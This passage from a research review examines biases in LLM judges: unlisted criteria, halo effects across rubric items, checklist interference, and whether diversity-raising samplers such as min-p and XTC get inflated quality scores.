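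An unrequested criterion could still account for part of the remainder. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, that criterion would have to determine most of the verdict yet be almost unrelated to correctness, completeness or style. It is hard to think of a property of the answers that fits, so noise seems more likely. For GPT-4o-mini, an unrequested criterion with a modest effect is more plausible.

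High adherence would not rule out an unlisted criterion either. If a judge adds half a point for variety to all five scores and to the verdict, the regression still fits perfectly. The spillover that Hu and colleagues found with their aspect-targeted edits could go unnoticed in the same way. R² can only detect criteria that affect the verdict without affecting the scores, and identifying those criteria requires searching the texts themselves for unlisted features.

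Judging each pair many times and averaging the results would reduce the noise, and fitting separate weights for each type of prompt would remove much of the misfit. Feuer and colleagues define a regression with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, but they don't use it in their adherence score.

### When the rubric sets no weights

If a rubric lists criteria without a rule for trading them off, a judge that picks a winner often has to decide the trade-off itself. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state the extra assumption. Their example is a question about how to get to a campus. Answer A offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B gives one short recommendation.

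| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The rubric allows both weightings, but A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first and B wins by the same margin under the second. In general, let x be the list of differences between the two answers' criterion scores and w a list of weights. The rubric determines a winner only if the weighted sum w·x has the same sign for every w it allows.

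Pan and colleagues tested six open models on short answers that a program could check against five yes-or-no criteria. With an ordinary prompt that allowed ties, the models picked a winner in 97% to 100% of the 895 pairs in which each answer was better on at least one criterion. They could use the tie option, since they nearly always called a tie when the two answers had identical scores. Between 13% and 32% of their choices didn't fit any single set of weights, which supports the worry about fixed-weight regressions. But swapping the order of the two answers also changed many verdicts, so shifting values may not be the reason.

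In a stricter test, the models saw no answers, only a list saying which answer was better on each criterion. The instructions banned weights and majority votes and said that neither answer wins when the criteria conflict. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the two had swapped places, and that answer was always better on more criteria. With no text to read, the models cannot have been rewarding varied prose or any other unlisted property of the writing. They were supplying a rule for combining the criteria, which is a different fault from adding a criterion.

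Arena-Hard Auto's rubric leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge and counts variety as part of style. A method that makes answers more varied but slightly less accurate could therefore win because the judge weighted style heavily. The rubric allows this, but a researcher who assumed that accuracy came first would misread the result.

A written rule for trade-offs helps newer judges. When the prompt gave no such rule, GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model Pan and colleagues tested, read the actual answers and picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. In 119 of those 176, it did not state the assumption behind its choice. When the prompt said that conflicts have no winner, it never picked one.

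The rule worked less well on ordinary chatbot answers, where the criteria are harder to score. Pan and colleagues tested it on 23 pairs of answers for which four people had agreed about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and that these criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Each choice followed correctly from the model's own criterion scores, but those scores didn't show the conflict that the people had seen. If variety has already raised the criterion scores, a rule for combining them will not remove its effect.

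## Essay grading and checklists: scoring criteria together or one at a time

Arena-Hard Auto's criterion scores were closely correlated, but real differences between the chatbots could explain much of that. Researchers have faced the same ambiguity in human ratings for a century. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be separate judgments, an effect he called a halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites his paper among its reasons for having LLM judges score one criterion per call. Essay grading is a good way to test that advice because some public essay collections include separate human scores for each criterion.

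A judge's scores can agree well with human scores on every criterion even if the judge doesn't tell the criteria apart. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of scoring language learners' writing, one human rater's overall ratings correlated more strongly with the reference scores for complexity, logicality and willingness (0.763, 0.762 and 0.750) than the same rater's separate ratings of those aspects did (0.737, 0.723 and 0.696). LLMs asked for one overall score sometimes showed the same pattern.

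### Measuring halo in essay scores

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a statistical model to separate halo from essay quality. The audit covers 2,377 essays and 12 judges from four providers, and Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and tests before collecting any scores. The main halo figures come from 977 of the essays, which were written in Portuguese as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The judge scored five competencies in a single call, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40.

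The model estimates how likely each score is. For essay n, judge j, competency d and repeat r,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − α_j − δ_d − ρ_r − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability of the k-th score on the scale. A better essay (higher θ) makes high scores likelier. A more severe judge (α) or a harder competency (δ) makes them less likely. The other two terms allow for differences between repeated runs (ρ) and between steps on the scale (τ).

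A residual is the judge's score minus the score the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts 120 on every competency for an essay. A judge that gives 160 on all five has five positive residuals, while a judge that gives 160 for grammar and 80 for argument has a positive residual for grammar and a negative one for argument. Halo is the correlation between two competencies' residuals, averaged over all ten pairs.

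The halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations between the judges' scores were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, because an essay good in one respect is usually good in others.

Even the residual measure can overstate halo. If a judge justifiably thinks better of an essay than the other raters do, all five of its residuals for that essay will be positive. The measure does not distinguish that disagreement from a general impression that affects every score.

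### The comparison with human raters

Sunkavalli's comparisons with human raters gave opposite answers about whether the judges' halo of 0.264 is high. The pre-registered comparison used trained raters who had scored two sets of English essays from ASAP, a 2012 essay-scoring competition. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' halo had to exceed the pooled value by more than 0.10, and it passed that threshold by 0.016. But the judges had scored different essays, in a different language and on different criteria.

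Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores:

| ASAP essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set. On set 7, none exceeded even the less halo-prone one.

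Adding the LLM judges to the statistical model raised the people's measured halo from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, even though the people's scores had not changed. This is probably because the 11 judges outnumber the two people in the estimate of each essay's quality. When people like an essay more than the judges do, all their trait scores are higher than the model predicts, and this counts as halo. The same calculation lowers the judges' measured halo if they tend to agree with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found such a tendency, with judges agreeing with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. So the reversal doesn't establish that LLMs have less halo than people. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and concedes that a result in the other direction might not have prompted the second check.

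### One call per criterion

Comparing a judge with itself avoids most of this difficulty. Sunkavalli had six cheap judges score 125 of the Portuguese essays, with each competency in a separate call. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory and fairly small, but it suggests that much of the halo in joint scoring comes from producing all five scores together.

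The remaining 0.16 can't have come from seeing the other scores. It is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that false facts lowered grammar scores even when judges scored one criterion per call, but it could also reflect the judges' differing opinions of whole essays.

### Checklist items that change each other's verdicts

Many newer benchmarks replace a few broad criteria with a checklist of specific items, which might seem to leave less room for a general impression. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the verdict on one item can still depend on which other items are in the prompt. The paper calls this rubric interference. For a judge M, a conversation c and an item r, a judge free of interference would satisfy

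M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two checklists R and R′ that contain r. Four tests change the checklist and keep the conversation and the item fixed:

- Expansion compares the verdict on an item judged alone with the verdict on the same item in the full checklist.
- Subsetting compares a small checklist with a larger one that contains it.
- Reordering shuffles the items.
- Noise injection adds items written for unrelated conversations.

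In the expansion test on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with yes-or-no items, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every item in both modes for only 36% of conversations. It was the largest of the four open models tested. The 36% figure overstates the disagreement because a single changed verdict makes the whole conversation count as a mismatch. The two modes agreed on 88.7% of individual items. If each item independently had an 88.7% chance of agreement, a nine-item checklist would match completely about 34% of the time.

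Interference was stronger on ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each item. Qwen3-32B's score for an item differed from the score it gave that item alone by an average of 0.20 points when the checklist had two items and 0.36 when it had eight. Qwen3-14B's scores matched on every item for 26% of answers after shuffling, and Qwen3-32B's did for 20% after irrelevant items were added.

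The paper attributes these changes to the checklist rather than random variation because the models gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time when rerun with different random seeds. This control is weaker than it seems if the reruns, like the paper's other evaluations, always took the model's most probable next word, because changing the seed would then make almost no difference. A borderline verdict might still flip after any small change to the prompt, even one unrelated to the other criteria. Comparing the interference with the effect of a rewording that keeps the prompt's meaning would show how much of the interference is specific to the checklist.

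Interference is also broader than halo, which pulls a judge's scores together, because joint scoring can push them apart. In the paper's worked example, Qwen3-14B graded a short answer about business ethics that gave no citation. It gave comprehension and factuality 3 out of 5 each when it scored them separately, but 4 and 2 when it scored them together. A researcher who looked only for excess correlation would miss this kind of change.

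### Training a judge to ignore the other items

The same paper proposes a remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains a model to judge items together as it would judge them alone. The training needs no human labels. At each step:

1. The model writes an analysis and a verdict for every item on the checklist.
2. A program cuts this text into one segment per item.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, processes each analysis with only its own item in the prompt, giving a probability for every possible next word.
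4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. A second term, with a weight of 0.4, keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the teacher would produce with the full checklist.

During training, the items also appear in random order, sometimes with irrelevant ones mixed in. The table shows the share of conversations or answers for which joint and isolated scoring agreed on every item, before and after training.

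| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK (three fixed skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |

The gains were large on the two benchmarks with graded scores. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B did not improve, and its agreement on individual items fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. Preliminary results were also weaker for reasoning models, because their text is harder to split into segments. On ResearchQA, ordinary fine-tuning on the isolated verdicts made Qwen3-14B about as consistent as SARA did, but it changed the model's original judgments more.

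SARA can only be as good as the isolated verdicts it trains a judge to match. The paper compared the HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of joint verdicts and 72.9% of isolated ones. Training lowered the joint figure to 73.1%. In this case the other checklist items may have been helping the judge, and SARA taught it to ignore them. Llama's isolated verdicts also agreed with GPT-4.1 less often than its joint ones, but its joint agreement rose after training, from 72.6% to 75.5%. For the two larger Qwen models, isolated verdicts agreed slightly more often than joint ones. Agreement with another LLM doesn't establish accuracy, but these figures give no reason to assume that the isolated verdict is correct when the two differ.

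Comparisons with human labels support the same conclusion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three LLM judges on samples from seven benchmarks, covering 5,003 text-criterion pairs, both with the whole rubric scored in one call and with a separate call for each criterion. Scoring whole rubrics cost about 45% less for the OpenAI and Google judges and 18% less for DeepSeek's, and the paper's main conclusions stayed the same. Those conclusions concern whether cheaper classifiers can replace LLM judges, so the comparison could have missed a modest halo effect, but it should have shown any large gain in accuracy from separate calls.

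Scoring criteria one at a time is therefore most justified when the separate scores matter, for instance when a researcher wants to know whether a new generation method improved plot but not style. If only an overall ranking is needed, the extra LLM calls may improve it very little.

### A criterion missing from the list

Separate calls remove one route by which an unwanted property can enter a score. To see which, extend the earlier model of unrequested credit to several criteria. Let q_c be what the text deserves on criterion c, let v be its variety, and let h_ck be the effect that the score on criterion k has on the score for c:

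score_c = q_c + Σ h_ck × score_k + λ_c × v, with the sum over the other criteria k.

Scoring each criterion in its own call sets every h to zero, because the judge no longer sees the other criteria or their scores. It doesn't change λ, because the judge still reads the varied text on every call. If a judge adds 0.2 points for variety to each of five isolated scores, the total is one point too high even though no criterion has influenced another.

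The halo statistic may not detect credit for variety either. If only one judge gave this credit, its residuals would rise and fall together, which would look like halo. But if all the judges give the same credit, it becomes part of the model's estimate of the essay's quality, θ, and does not appear in the residuals.

This worry is realistic because different LLMs make similar errors. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that three models gave to psychology students' work. After allowing for the human mark, the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. Adding judges to a panel would not cancel a preference they share.

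### Vocabulary in essay marks

The same study provides direct evidence on variety within a text. Corsi and colleagues collected 761 assignments from three British universities, used 153 to choose a prompt for each model, and reported results on the other 608. They measured 33 features in each assignment, including several indices of lexical diversity, and condensed them into six components. They estimated how strongly each component predicted the marks, holding the other components and the university constant. The table gives the change in marks (out of 100) per unit of the three components that mattered most.

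| Component | Human markers | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical richness and diversity | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Length and information density | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

An assignment one standard deviation above average in lexical richness got about 1.6 extra marks from human markers, 1.5 from GPT-5.4, 2.4 from Gemini and 2.3 from Claude. Gemini and Claude thus rewarded lexical richness about 40% more than the human markers. This difference is under one mark, while the models' marks were off by about seven marks on average. It is also uncertain, because it is only roughly one and a half standard errors if the human and model estimates are treated as independent.

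The spread of the models' marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, so one extra mark moves an assignment further up a model's ranking than up a person's. Relative to the spread of marks, even GPT-5.4 gave vocabulary more weight than people did. The vocabulary component combines several measures, so it can't show whether the models favoured a wider range of words or rarer ones.

The six components and the university together explained 11.1% of the variance in human marks and 32.0% to 36.5% in each model's. This difference is weaker evidence that the models prefer style than it appears, because human marks contain more random variation, which lowers the explained share even if people and models value the same things equally. The sentence-complexity result is stronger evidence, since all three models gave higher marks to more complex prose and the human marks showed no such relationship.

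The models were not clearly asked to score either property. Claude's prompt contained no criteria. GPT-5.4's and Gemini's prompts named each university's criteria, and Cambridge's seven cover things like argument, originality and use of sources, but not language. Better students may write richer prose, but that alone can't explain why the models gave it more credit than the human markers did, since both marked the same assignments. The models could still have noticed real merit that the human markers missed, which correlations can't rule out.

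*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* found a similar tendency in 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The LLM, Qwen, gave more weight than human raters to grammatical accuracy, sophisticated vocabulary and complex syntax. In Qwen's scores, complex vocabulary even compensated for mistakes in grammar and spelling. Sophisticated vocabulary usually means rarer words, though, so this finding is more relevant to word choice than to diversity.

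### Changing the wording and keeping the content

Rewriting a text tests more directly whether its vocabulary affects the score. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One version of each paper had features that linguists associate with native English writing, including more varied vocabulary, and another had features they associate with non-native writing. Neither contained deliberate errors. Six LLM reviewers then scored each version separately.

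The average lexical diversity was 63.9 for the native-style papers and 58.0 for the others. The measure, MTLD, is roughly the number of words a text goes on before repetition pushes its share of different words below a fixed level. The effect on the reviews was small and varied between models. The native-style versions also had rarer words and more varied sentences, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from lexical diversity. The 10% difference in MTLD is also mild compared with what some generation methods might produce.

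A second pair of rewrites changed how confident the papers sounded. Reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions, even though these had slightly lower lexical diversity than the hesitant ones (60.8 against 62.9), so tone evidently mattered more to these reviewers than varied vocabulary.

A scoring system designed to keep style out can also do so fairly well. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested one that grades short answers about workplace and study dilemmas. An LLM looks for specific behaviours, such as proposing a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression trained on human ratings converts these into a score from 1 to 5. Rewriting 545 answers at higher and lower reading levels generally made little difference to the scores. Pasting a second copy of an answer after the first lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, whereas the older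 judges that Zheng and colleagues tested mostly preferred answers padded with repetition. Walsh and Ivan did not ask the LLM to rate the same answers for overall quality, so the improvement could come from the narrow questions, the human-trained regression or a newer model.

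## Min-p and XTC: judging sampling methods built to raise diversity

Rewriting the conference papers changed their vocabulary only mildly. Changing the sampling method, the rule a model uses to pick each next word, can make text much more varied. Min-p and XTC are two sampling methods, and their developers claim that both increase diversity with no loss of quality. Raters scored quality and diversity (or creativity) separately for each method, so if one score influenced the other, the main evidence for the method would be unreliable.

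### How the two methods pick words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling rule usually adjusts these probabilities before drawing a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, so the text becomes more varied and, at high enough temperatures, incoherent. Top-p sampling reduces this incoherence by keeping only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a total of p, often 0.9.

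Min-p instead uses a cutoff that depends on how confident the model is. As Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) define it in *Turning Up the Heat*, a token v stays in the draw only if

P(v) ≥ p_base × p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest token and p_base is a setting, usually 0.05 or 0.1. One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that should continue with "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where top-p still allows "water" and "a". Min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

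XTC, short for "Exclude Top Choices", removes likely tokens instead of unlikely ones. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on min-p, describe it in *XTC*. At each step where at least two tokens each have a probability of τ or more, there is a probability ρ that the method removes all of them except the least likely one. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The table applies both methods to an invented set of probabilities, with p_base and τ at 0.1 and ρ at 1.

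| Next word | Original | After min-p | After XTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 50% | 61% | 0% |
| lasted | 20% | 24% | 0% |
| left | 12% | 15% | 40% |
| all others, each under 5% | 18% | 0% | 60% |

At a fixed temperature, min-p makes text less varied than plain sampling because it just removes unlikely words. It can raise diversity only by letting the user choose a higher temperature without getting nonsense, whereas XTC raises diversity directly.

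### The original evidence for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B respond to the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Each sampling method had a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" setting. For every combination, 54 people read three short samples and gave the set two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well the stories fulfilled the prompt and one for how different they felt from each other. In the original paper, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p scored higher than top-p in all settings.

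The table gives the average scores for the high-diversity settings, plus the low-diversity setting of top-p, which turned out to matter.

| Temperature and rating | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 | Top-p 0.1 (low diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 | 5.96 |
| 1, diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 | 2.40 |
| 2, quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 5.43 |
| 2, diversity | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 | 1.83 |
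| 3, quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 | 5.75 |
| 3, diversity | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 | 2.25 |

GPT-4 Turbo also judged creative writing that a smaller model, openchat-3.5, produced under different sampling methods. For each comparison, it read one text from the method under test and one from plain sampling at temperature 1. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of its comparisons against plain sampling.

### What the reanalysis established

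Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found serious faults. The original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of all the human ratings. Its significance test had also pooled every setting, including top-p at 0.1, which lowered top-p's average. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p separately with top-p and plain sampling in the high-diversity settings, 5 of 12 tests favoured min-p at the usual 5% level. After a correction for running 12 tests, only the comparison with plain sampling on quality at temperature 3 still did.

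This refutes the claim that the data showed consistent superiority, but it doesn't show that min-p is no better. Min-p had the highest average in all six rows of the table. A more basic problem is that all the raters read the same three stories per setting, so the tests can't show whether three other stories would have scored the same. Plain sampling gives a rough idea of how much the choice of stories matters, because it has no diversity setting but was scored in both the low-diversity and high-diversity parts of the survey. At temperature 1, its two results differed by 0.41 points on quality and 0.58 on diversity. Nine of min-p's 12 leads in the high-diversity settings were smaller than these differences.

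The LLM judge's results had problems too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p's developers had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. Trying more settings gives a method more chances to score high by luck. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, recalls that a labmate could make almost any sampling method look best by not controlling for this. Min-p's 56.5% win rate may be partly luck, since the same setting won only 52.9% (±3.7 points) with a different random seed. For temperature 1, the original paper also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01%, not 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07%, not 50.43%).

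### The authors' replies and a second study

Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing scores, explained that they had pooled the data, and replaced top-p's win rate with the higher figure. In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) objects that they changed the paper after peer review ended and that their public comment about the changes was misleading and incomplete.

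They also ran a second human study. The software in the first study had applied temperature after removing unlikely tokens, not before, and they argued that this had hidden much of min-p's advantage. The new study used different software, less extreme settings for top-p, and one complete story per setting in place of three short samples. It also told raters to penalize incoherence, because some people in the first study had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a plainly garbled passage. (Two commercial chatbots gave that passage 3 or 4.)

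This time, the differences at high temperatures were large. In one comparison at temperature 3, min-p scored 5.80 for quality and top-p scored 1.23. But every method scored at least 6.67 at temperature 1, so Schaeffer and colleagues see no reason for someone who wants the best stories to use the settings where min-p wins by a wide margin. Nguyen and colleagues reply that users often choose a temperature first, and that min-p keeps text readable at temperatures where other methods fail. The data support both positions, which are compatible.

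### Whether raters mixed quality with diversity

None of these faults depends on raters having confused the two scores, and the reanalysis did not test for that. The published averages allow a rough check. In the first study, the correlation between average quality and average diversity across the 18 combinations of method and setting is 0.92. It drops to 0.54 without the three top-p 0.1 results. In the second study it is 0.98, or above 0.99 after correcting an apparent misprint. (The paper gives one min-p diversity score as 7.80, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the released ratings.)

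Quality, or the raters' enjoyment, seems to have largely determined the second study's diversity score. Raters saw only one story per setting, so the score can't have measured set diversity. It doesn't seem to have measured variety within a text either. Plain sampling at temperature 3 produces almost random words, which are about as varied as text can be, yet raters gave it about 1 out of 10 for diversity. Across the ten settings with average quality above 5, where the text was readable, the quality and diversity scores had a correlation of 0.94.

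The wording of the survey may have encouraged this. In the first study, the diversity scale ran from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse". One rater called plain sampling "most diverse and most interesting". Another found that plain sampling's stories differed more from each other, but that all three methods were about equally creative.

That is leakage from quality into diversity. Leakage from diversity into quality would make a method look better merely for being varied, and the top-p 0.1 results are the best candidate for it. At this setting, the most likely token usually has a probability above the 10% limit, so the model almost always picks it, and the three samples were probably near-copies of one story. The average diversity score was 5.2 points lower than with top-p at 0.9, as it should be, but quality was also 1.8 points lower, even though repetition doesn't make an individual story worse.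 If the individual stories were equally good at both settings, raters gave about 0.34 points of quality for each point of diversity, which is the λ of the earlier model.

The stories may not have been equally good, because always choosing the most likely word can produce dull prose. GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons suggest that this effect is small, at least for openchat-3.5. Text written this way won 46.6% of comparisons with plain sampling, which is within the margin of error of 50%. The raters may also have been following their instructions. The prompt asked for a creative story, and someone who receives the same story three times could reasonably say that the outputs together fulfilled it less well.

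The individual ratings are public and would allow a better test. If people who rate a set's quality above the set's average also tend to rate its diversity above average, that would be evidence of a halo, though it could also mean that they noticed different things in the stories from other raters. Neither paper reports this correlation.

Nguyen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare min-p with top-p, with joint scoring of creativity, originality, narrative flow, emotional impact and imagery. Min-p scored higher on all five, by 0.43 to 0.70 points out of 10, with the largest gain on narrative flow. The judge didn't reward randomness itself. For stories by a small Llama model using min-p, creativity scores fell from 6.33 at temperature 0.5 to 2.12 at temperature 3. But the comparison is noisy. For the same model at temperature 0.5, where the two methods should produce very similar writing,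 their creativity scores differed by 1.40 points.

### XTC under two LLM judges

Weidmann and colleagues tested XTC mainly on Gemma 3 27B, with 24 creative prompts. At ρ = 1 and τ = 0.1, XTC raised Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number, from 0.609 to 0.689, and the score rose on every prompt. Responses to the same prompt also overlapped less, so diversity increased both within each text and across the set of responses.

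Claude Opus 4.7 and an older model, GPT-4o, then scored the texts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria fixed in advance, including overall quality, creativity, repetition, lexical diversity and fluency. They read one text at a time, in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced it. The table gives the average change from plain sampling over 24 pairs, with 95% intervals. A positive change in repetition means the judge found the text less repetitive.

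| Criterion | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | −0.09 (−0.41 to +0.23) | +0.05 (−0.15 to +0.28) |
| Creativity | +0.09 (−0.18 to +0.36) | +0.39 (+0.11 to +0.65) |
| Repetition | +0.45 (+0.14 to +0.77) | +0.51 (+0.22 to +0.78) |
| Lexical diversity | +0.23 (0.00 to +0.45) | +0.28 (+0.04 to +0.50) |

GPT-4o gave the texts higher scores for creativity and variety, but its overall score hardly changed. On texts by Llama 3.3 70B, Opus's scores for creativity and lexical diversity also rose clearly, while its overall quality score did not. This is evidence against the idea that diversity raises quality ratings by much. However, both judges had separate criteria for variety, and a judge that can give only one quality score might behave differently.

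With only 24 pairs, the intervals are too wide to rule out a meaningful amount of unrequested credit. If XTC left true quality unchanged, they are consistent with up to 0.28 points of such credit from GPT-4o and 0.23 from Opus. The first figure is almost three quarters of the rise in the creativity score that GPT-4o gave. Narrowing GPT-4o's interval to about 0.05 points either side would take roughly 450 pairs.

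True quality may also have changed. Less repetition should improve a story, but forcing the model away from its most likely words could make the prose less natural. If the judge gives credit for variety, its score could hide that loss.

Results for a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, make this possibility harder to dismiss. When Weidmann and colleagues combined XTC with a temperature of 1.3, Opus scored the output 0.67 points lower on fluency (0.25 to 1.08) but only 0.04 lower overall. It scored creativity just 0.04 higher, which is too little to explain why the overall score barely fell. Either credit for something else made up for the lost fluency, or the overall score doesn't respond much to fluency. If it doesn't, it might not respond much to other changes either, and its stability under XTC would be weaker evidence against leakage.

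Weidmann and colleagues also report an average over all seven criteria. XTC gets 8.15 from Opus and 8.08 from GPT-4o, while top-p gets 7.12 and 7.18. (They describe these as ratings from 1 to 10, which doesn't match the scale of 1 to 5 used elsewhere.) The average includes creativity, repetition and lexical diversity, so a more varied text can score higher without any leakage between criteria. A reader could easily mistake the average for a measure of quality and conclude that XTC writes much better stories, but neither judge's overall score shows a clear improvement.

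### What people preferred

The human study of XTC was larger. Weidmann and colleagues generated pairs of responses to 100 creative-writing prompts, one with XTC and one with plain sampling. Three workers from a pool of 150 on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each pair without knowing which response used XTC. They chose the better response or declared a tie on each of two criteria, "Creativity & Interestingness" and "General Quality & Fluency".

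XTC won 62.3% of the creativity comparisons and lost 21.0%. On quality, it won or tied 84.4% and won significantly more often than it lost. So people, unlike the LLM judges, saw an improvement in quality. They agreed with each other somewhat better on creativity (Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on quality (0.44).

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The human study had four times as many prompts and used pairwise comparison, which is more sensitive. If the improvement was real, the LLM judges may have missed it. But the same people answered both questions about each pair, so a preference for the more interesting response could also have influenced their choice on quality. Having one group answer only the quality question would remove that influence, and an LLM judge could compare the same 100 pairs with the same instructions. If the judge favoured XTC on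 quality more often than people did, that would be much better evidence than the published scores that it credits criteria it was not asked to score.

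## Sets of stories, ideas and solutions rated for quality and diversity

The people who compared XTC with plain sampling read one response from each method at a time. Raters who read a whole set can also see how varied it is, so their judgments of quality and diversity can influence each other, as the min-p ratings suggested.

### People rating sets of stories

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write more varied stories. They compared their method, DivLM, with two earlier training methods that also aim for diversity, DQO and DDPO. For each of 30 prompts, three people read five stories by the same model and rated the set from 1 to 5, separately for quality and diversity.

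For the automatic diversity score, an LLM judge labels each story's genre, tone and narrative style and lists the names in it. A program then calculates how evenly the labels are spread over ten stories and how rarely the names recur. The judge never rates diversity, so bad writing can't directly lower the score.

| Method | Quality (people) | Diversity (people) | Automatic quality, 0–1 | Automatic diversity, 0–1 | Embedding distance |
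|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.983 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.534 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

(Embedding distance is the average difference in meaning between two stories, as a separate model measures it.)

DDPO's stories were poor, with only 1.7% counted as complete and 60% containing comments about the story or to the user. DDPO is about four fifths of the way from DQO to DivLM on the automatic diversity score, and slightly ahead of DivLM on embedding distance. Human raters placed its diversity only an eighth of the way from DQO to DivLM. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that raters may be reluctant to call a set diverse when its stories are bad. If that accounts for the whole shortfall, each point of quality DDPO lost lowered its human diversity rating by about 0.3 points.

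They did not test this explanation, and at least one other is possible. Readers can often tell a story's genre and tone from its opening, but they can't see how an unfinished story ends, so people may have seen fewer real differences between DDPO's plots. Cutting DivLM's stories off at the same point and having people rate them again would distinguish between the two explanations.

Comparing DQO with DivLM tests for leakage in the other direction, from diversity into quality. People rated DivLM's sets 1.05 points more diverse than DQO's but only 0.01 points higher in quality. If the two methods' stories were equally good, as the automatic checks suggest, these raters gave almost no quality credit for diversity, even though they saw the whole set. The min-p raters, by contrast, seemed to mark down quality when a set contained near-copies.

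The published averages come without margins of error. Each rests on 90 ratings, and if individual ratings vary by about one point, chance could move the quality difference by 0.3 points either way. The quality ratings could therefore still include a moderate amount of credit for diversity.

### Quality scored one response at a time

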